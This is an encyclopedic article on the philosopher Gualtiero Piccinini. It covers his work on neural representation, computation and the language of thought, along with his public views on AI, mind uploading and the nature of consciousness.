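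Piccinini denies that computation requires representation, but he thinks the brain's computations usually involve it. In "The Cognitive Neuroscience Revolution" (2016), he and Boone argue that neuroscientists now explain cognition in terms of computations and representations at several levels of neural mechanism, and that this breaks with the older cognitive science, which kept psychology separate from neuroscience. "From symbols to icons" (Williams and Colling 2018) builds on that paper and argues that part of the revolution is a shift from seeing mental representations as arbitrary symbols to seeing them as icons, which share some of the structure of what they represent.

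Thomson and Piccinini make a bolder claim. Philosophers usually treat representations as theoretical posits, things we believe in because a good theory mentions them. Thomson and Piccinini say that experimenters now routinely observe and manipulate them, so representations are as real as neurons. They ask three things of a sensory representation:

- The signal carries information about something outside the system.
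- Similar signals correspond to similar states of the world.
- The system uses the signals to guide behaviour.

Their clearest example is area MT, a region of the visual cortex. Recordings from monkeys show that almost every neuron there responds to movement, with strong responses to a particular direction, and that neurons for similar directions sit close together. This could be mere correlation, but two other experiments indicate that the brain uses this activity to judge motion. When researchers electrically stimulated one small cluster while monkeys judged which way something was moving, the monkeys tended to choose that cluster's direction. When researchers shut MT down chemically, the monkeys became much worse at judging motion but did as well as before on other visual tasks.

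In another experiment, researchers genetically tagged the cells that were active while an animal explored a chamber. Later, when the animal was no longer in that chamber, they used light to reactivate those cells while giving it a shock to the foot. The animal froze when it was back in the first chamber, although it had never received a shock there. Reactivating the cells had apparently stood in for being in the chamber.

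The results for movement are harder to interpret. Neurons in the motor cortex begin firing about a tenth of a second before a monkey moves its hand, and many fire most for one direction. But direction, speed, force and muscle activity tend to change together, and researchers still disagree about which of them the neurons represent. The neuroscientist Mark Churchland has argued against the idea that individual neurons represent velocity. Thomson and Piccinini count his view as another theory of representation, because a paper by his group mentions an "implicit representation" of muscle activity. Even so, an experiment can show that some activity causes a movement without showing what the activity represents.

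Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, bases a general objection on this kind of gap. An electrode measures voltage. To call the activity a representation, we have to decide that it has a content and the right sort of function, and for that we need a theory of what representations are. She compares this to the difference between seeing puddles and seeing rain.

Drayson also considers the argument from manipulation, which goes back to the philosopher Ian Hacking. Hacking believed in electrons because physicists could spray them at things, whichever theory of electrons was correct. She grants that the MT experiments intervene directly on neural activity, but somebody who doesn't believe in representations can accept every result and say that the researchers changed how some neurons fired. In her view the experiments are at best evidence for theories that include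 representations, and those theories were already in dispute.

Drayson seems to be right about this. Thomson and Piccinini note that scientists often use theories to design experiments and interpret the results. For example, the first precise recordings of spikes depended on Ohm's law. But nobody in the debate about neurons doubted Ohm's law, whereas opponents of representation reject the theory of content. Still, the objection weakens Piccinini's position less than it may appear to. He told Drayson in 2025 that he is a scientific realist, meaning he is willing to believe in the unobserved things that successful theories describe, so he can keep the experiments as evidence and give up the claim that they end the debate.

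### *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* and later work

Piccinini brought these arguments together in *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* (2020). He calls it "the culmination of my career up to now" in UMSL's *Philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's new book dives into the computational theory of cognition*. He began the book soon after *Physical Computation* came out in 2015 and finished the manuscript in 2019. Articles written years apart are not always consistent, he said, so he had to revise them and fill the gaps.

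In the book, Piccinini explains cognition by mechanisms at many levels, from single neurons to large systems, and treats no level as more real than the others. These mechanisms compute in the generic sense, and the signals they process are mostly representations. He describes neural representations as internal states that vary with things outside, have causal connections to them, can occur in their absence and can guide behaviour. This description doesn't require digits, so he can accept neural representations without accepting that the brain is digital. He concludes that psychologists must take into account what is known about neurons when they posit computations, rather than positing whichever ones seem to explain behaviour best.

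The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a symposium on the book in 2022. Piccinini contributed a short summary and a much longer reply, "Neurocognitive Mechanisms: Some Clarifications". He has since applied the same framework to knowledge. A 2024 paper argues that knowing a fact is a kind of know-how, which includes being able to represent the fact and use it to guide action. *Neurocognitive Foundations of Mind* (2025), a volume he edited, argues that cognitive neuroscience is becoming a single integrated science, and criticizes many philosophers and scientists for still writing as if it did not exist.

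In the report on the language of thought, Piccinini tests the framework on Fodor's theory of an inner language, which Fodor took to be much like the formal languages that computers use. Piccinini accepts that some thoughts have a structure like that of language, but rejects the claim that the brain encodes them digitally. A language does not need digits, because people can write sentences in cursive or in pictographs, neither of which he counts as digital. Sorting things into sharp categories does not need digits either, since animals do it with graded neural signals.

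Defenders of Fodor's theory often argue that some simple type of neural network cannot do something people can do, such as combine ideas systematically, whereas a digital system can. Piccinini replies that other kinds of non-digital system might also be able to do it. Brains are finite, and many different designs can produce the same abilities, so behaviour alone does not show which design the brain has.

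Piccinini's own evidence for language-like thought comes mostly from language itself. Brain activity reflects some of the structure of sentences as people produce and understand them, and many people report an inner monologue, which can also be detected in brain recordings. This supports a much narrower theory than that of Fodor, who thought the inner code came first and made learning a language possible. Piccinini does not yet offer a detailed model of how his alternative, a non-digital language of thought, would work. He is writing a book on the subject.

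### From rejecting computationalism to defending it

Piccinini wrote on his old UMSL research page that "the computational theory of mind needs to be rejected anyway", but his 2020 book defends the computational theory of cognition. Most of this apparent reversal comes from a change in what he means by "computation".

On the old page, Piccinini notes that four of his papers from 2007 and 2008 were only about digital computation. One of them divided neural networks into those that compute and those that don't, and put brains in the second group. Yet elsewhere on the page he says that cognition requires computation in the generic sense. So he already rejected the digital theory and accepted the generic one, and he still holds both views in the 2020 book.

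Piccinini quotes a 2005 message in which Fodor agreed that neural processes do not look digital and concluded that what people call computational neurology "isn't computational". Piccinini accepted this fact about neurons too, but he widened the definition of computation and so could go on calling the brain a computing system.

Some of the change goes beyond definitions. On the old page, Piccinini wrote that we should "consider the possibility" that neural computation is its own kind of computation, and by 2020 he was arguing that it is. He also changed his mind about which theory matters. In 2010, he took the digital version to be the mainstream theory and the one in dispute. In *The Computational Theory of Cognition*, a blog post about the 2020 book, he treats the generic version as the part of McCulloch and Pitts's idea that was right and the digital version as an overreach. He admits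 there that he used to define computation differently, but says "the underlying idea is the same".

That is mostly true, but the theory he defends is weaker than the one he rejected. It would also have been true if the brain had turned out to be a digital or analog computer. Neuroscientists could still overturn his more specific claim, that neural computation is its own kind of computation, by finding digits in the brain.

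## Public statements on artificial intelligence, mind uploading and consciousness

Piccinini has been cautious in public about whether a computer could have a mind like ours, mainly because he doubts that computation is all there is to consciousness. He is cautious even though he thinks that the brain computes and that computation does not depend on any one material.

### The 2019 interview

In June 2019, Piccinini and two UMSL computer scientists, Badri Adhikari and Cezary Janikow, discussed AI in *Ask an Expert* (2019), a question-and-answer feature in UMSL Daily, the university's news site. The interviewer asked whether a computer could reproduce the mind's processes. Piccinini said that people who expect to upload their minds, or expect computers to overtake us, assume that a machine can have all the significant powers of a mind. He said that we don't understand many of those powers,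 so we don't know how to begin replicating them.

Piccinini said that deep learning, in which large artificial neural networks learn from data, was more powerful than earlier methods and could do things that people cannot. But nobody understood how a mind creates ideas, and he thought computers had not yet made creative products as complex as people's.

That was a judgement about 2019. Since then, AI systems have learned to write stories and software and have found new mathematical proofs. The engineers who built these systems did not first have to work out how people have ideas, so Piccinini was probably also wrong to suggest that they would have to.

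Piccinini called consciousness "the biggest mystery". If it is not physical, he said, it will be very difficult to replicate in a machine. Even if it is physical, he did not think anybody had a good idea of how to try. This is a weaker claim than that conscious machines are impossible, or than the article's headline, which says that your phone won't become self-aware. Others have since been more optimistic. In 2023 a team that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio used a range of mainstream scientific theories to assess AI, and found no obvious technological barriers to building a conscious system. But scientists still disagree about which of those theories is right, and Piccinini's remark was about that kind of ignorance. Engineers might also build a conscious machine without understanding how they had done it, as they did with creative machines. It would be much harder to tell that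 they had succeeded, because nobody can check for experience the way a mathematician checks a proof.

The interviewer also asked him to explain the singularity, a supposed future point at which machines overtake humans. He distinguished a stronger version, in which machines become more intelligent than humans and develop a full conscious mind, from a weaker one, in which they only become more intelligent. He said that some people fear a robot takeover and others hope the singularity will save the planet from climate change, but he made no prediction himself.

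He was more worried that people with bad intentions could use AI to exploit or manipulate us collectively, which he said is "what we have to be afraid of right now". He mentioned the 2016 US election and warned against a society in which the party with the most control over manipulative AI wins elections. He wanted "some kind of barriers" to protect people, and thought politicians had barely begun to discuss them.

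Piccinini did not say whether the barriers should be laws. When the interviewer asked directly about regulation, Janikow answered that he was doubtful, because regulators would have to get ahead of a technology that nobody fully understands yet. Piccinini ended by saying that much of what AI makes possible improves our lives.

### Why Piccinini thinks uploading would fail

Piccinini first gave a talk called "The Myth of Mind Uploading" in Lisbon in June 2016, and he repeated it in Chicago in 2018 and in Florida in 2019. He gave a short version of the argument in a 2017 UMSL magazine profile, saying that there is no evidence that anyone can upload a mind, and that even if a computer could simulate one, "the simulation would just be a replica, and there is no immortality in that."

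The full version came out as a book chapter in 2021. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, uploading requires three assumptions:

- We can build realistic computer simulations of human brains.
- Those simulations would have conscious minds like the ones that the brains have.
- The person whose brain we simulate would survive in the simulation.

Piccinini argues that the assumptions about building simulations and about their consciousness are implausible, and that the assumption about survival is false. He concludes that we will not upload our minds and most likely will not upload anything that resembles them.

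A realistic simulation of the brain would need more than a map of its connections. Piccinini cites work by the neuroscientist Eve Marder on neuromodulators, chemicals that change how a circuit behaves without changing its wiring. A simulation would have to include their effects too. This is a reason to expect the work to be hard, but it does not show that it is impossible.

A simulated calculator, unlike a simulated hurricane, does the same thing as the original, because adding is a computation and the computer running the simulation carries it out. Piccinini thinks that brains compute, so he cannot dismiss a simulated brain as easily as a simulated hurricane. If consciousness were only computation, a good enough simulation of the brain would presumably have it. His scepticism therefore depends on the claim that consciousness involves more than computation, which he and Anderson make in *The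 Physical Signature of Computation*.

The philosopher David Chalmers takes the opposite view. According to a summary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he sees no reason to deny consciousness to a system organised like a human brain, unless biological material has some magic ingredient. He grants that we have no idea how silicon could be conscious, but adds that we have no idea how neurons could be either. This is a good reply to anyone who argues from ignorance alone, as Piccinini more or less did in 2019, but it does not show that organisation is enough for consciousness.

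### Would the upload be you?

Suppose a machine scans your brain without harming it and starts a perfect simulation. The simulation remembers your childhood and thinks it is you, but you are still in your own body and will still die. On Piccinini's view, the machine has made a replica and has not prolonged your life.

Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, cites Piccinini's chapter as an example of this common view and argues against it. Keith Wiley, a board member of the mind-uploading organisation Carboncopies, objects that the story assumes its conclusion by calling the person in the old body "you" from the start. The upload remembers walking into the clinic just as clearly, and would say the procedure had worked. Wiley thinks one person has divided into two, as a cell does, and that both are equally continuations of the original.

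Wiley compares a person to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which has thousands of recordings and manuscripts but is only one symphony. Nobody thinks a new recording is a lesser symphony. He likewise thinks a person is a pattern that more than one body can carry. Two people with the same pattern become different once they have different experiences, but neither has a better claim to the past they share.

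He also uses medical cases to show that survival does not require an unbroken stream of experience. Doctors have revived patients whose body temperature had fallen below 14°C, although neurons stop working below about 21°C. In the most extreme case, according to Wiley, no neuron fired for an hour. Yet nobody believes that the patient died and a copy woke up in her place.

These cases count against the view that a person lasts only as long as their stream of consciousness. They are less of a problem for the view that a person lasts as long as their brain, since the patient who woke up had the same brain as before. Piccinini seems closer to this second view. In their 2015 chapter "No Mental Life after Brain Death", he and Bahar argue that mental life ends at brain death because mental functions depend on particular parts of the brain.

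Another difficulty for Wiley's account is that the two people who leave the clinic are not identical to each other, so they cannot both be strictly identical to the one who went in. Wiley accepts this and suggests a looser relation that runs only backwards in time, so that we can ask who somebody used to be but not who they will become. He advises anyone who would hate to wake up in the old body to choose a procedure that destroys it. But the upload would exist either way, so destroying the body only removes the person who would have woken up in it. People who want immortality usually want to go on living themselves, and in that sense Piccinini seems to be right. If they only want someone to continue their memories and plans, a replica might be enough.

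Uploading could also be gradual, with artificial parts replacing the brain bit by bit. Chalmers thinks this offers a better chance of survival than scanning, and there would be no moment at which two people exist. In a note to his chapter, Piccinini says that slowly merging with digital technology faces similar difficulties, but he leaves the argument for later work. That omission is the biggest gap in his case, because "replica" fits a gradual change much less well.

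### Is consciousness good for anything?

Piccinini's early work on consciousness was mostly about evidence. In several papers from 2003 onwards, he argued that scientists can use people's reports about their own experience as data. He then turned to why there is any experience at all. In 2012 he presented a paper on this at a summer school in Montreal, after asking readers of the Brains blog for comments.

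In *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015) suggest that phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience that is missing in dreamless sleep, may be a by-product of complex brains or may have spread by chance. Many people assume that it evolved because it helps us survive. In architecture, a spandrel is the curved space left between the arches under a dome. Artists have covered spandrels with fine paintings, but builders did not put them there for that purpose. A biological example is the eye's blind spot, which does nothing useful and exists because nerve fibres leave the eye through a hole in the retina.

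Robinson and colleagues argue that natural selection acts only on what an organism does. If a conscious animal and an unconscious one behave identically, selection cannot favour either. They point out that computers already perform many tasks that require thought in humans, such as playing chess, and that we can explain everything these machines do without mentioning experience. Machines have become far more capable since 2015, which strengthens the argument if they are still not conscious, but also makes it harder to assume that they aren't.

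Even if an unconscious machine could do everything we do, consciousness could still have a function in us, just as pumping blood is the heart's function even though an artificial pump can do it. Robinson and colleagues partly concede this, accepting that consciousness would have a function if it were simply how animals on Earth came to do certain things, much as DNA is how they came to reproduce. Their better argument is that nobody has found a function for consciousness that researchers generally accept.

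Some evidence also counts against the view that consciousness is a by-product. During complex partial seizures, people who seem to have lost consciousness may go on driving or playing the piano, but they appear unable to make important decisions or form new plans. This suggests that planning requires consciousness. Robinson and colleagues reply that a seizure might affect planning and consciousness separately. They accept that consciousness may turn out to be useful, but want to keep the by-product view available in case it does not.

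They leave open whether computers could be conscious. They suggest that consciousness might arise, as a law of nature, in any sufficiently powerful information processor, which would presumably include computers. But they also describe a robot that behaves just like a human and feels nothing, although it gives off more heat and has a different electromagnetic field. If both are possible, we could not tell from behaviour alone whether a machine or a person was conscious. If consciousness spread by chance, some of us might lack it, and they warn that "philosophical zombies may be walking among us!"

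### Consciousness as a physical quality

The 2015 paper also mentions the philosopher John Heil, who holds that every basic property is both a quality and a power. A ball's roundness, for example, is part of what the ball is like and also enables it to roll. Heil uses the qualitative side of properties to explain what experience feels like, and their powers to explain what minds do. Robinson and colleagues say only that their suggestion is compatible with Heil's view.

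Piccinini went further in a September 2021 online talk, "Qualitativism: Consciousness Consists of Physical Qualities". Its title indicates that he takes consciousness to be physical, but to consist of qualities. He repeated the talk as a keynote in Bucharest in June 2022, and in 2023 he spoke on "Consciousness, Causal Powers, and Physical Qualities" at Sussex, Adelaide and Columbia.

Qualitativism fits well with his doubts about uploading. On the mechanistic account, computation depends only on differences that many materials can have, so a description of a computation leaves out most of the material's qualities. If consciousness is one of the qualities left out, a computer could copy the brain's computations without being conscious. But silicon has physical qualities too, and qualitativism alone does not rule out that some of them are conscious. Piccinini also needs to explain why some physical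 qualities are experiences while others, such as those of a rock, presumably are not.

### Language models and brain-like hardware

Piccinini gave the talk on causal powers and physical qualities again in November 2024, online, for an event in Santiago called "Consciousness, Computation, and AI". In 2025 he became a member of the World Academy of Artificial Consciousness. In June of that year he was a discussant for an online talk by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez on large language models and the computational theory of mind.

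Piccinini's 2025 curriculum vitae lists no published articles on language models. But his view that behaviour alone does not reveal the brain's design suggests that a model that writes fluent English would not show that the brain works as the model does.

The issue on neuromorphic AI that he is editing with Johannes Brinz is closer to his own work. An ordinary computer simulates a neuron by calculating numbers that describe it, but in some neuromorphic chips, voltages rise and fall much as they do in a neuron. If neural computation is its own kind of computation, as Piccinini believes, such a chip might perform it, while a laptop would only model it. That could bring engineers closer to an artificial brain without settling whether that brain would be conscious.

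Piccinini has continued to speak to wider audiences, including on the podcasts *Consciousness Live!* in March 2024 and *Scientific Sense* in June 2025. His curriculum vitae lists no paper or talk on regulating the most advanced AI models or on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.
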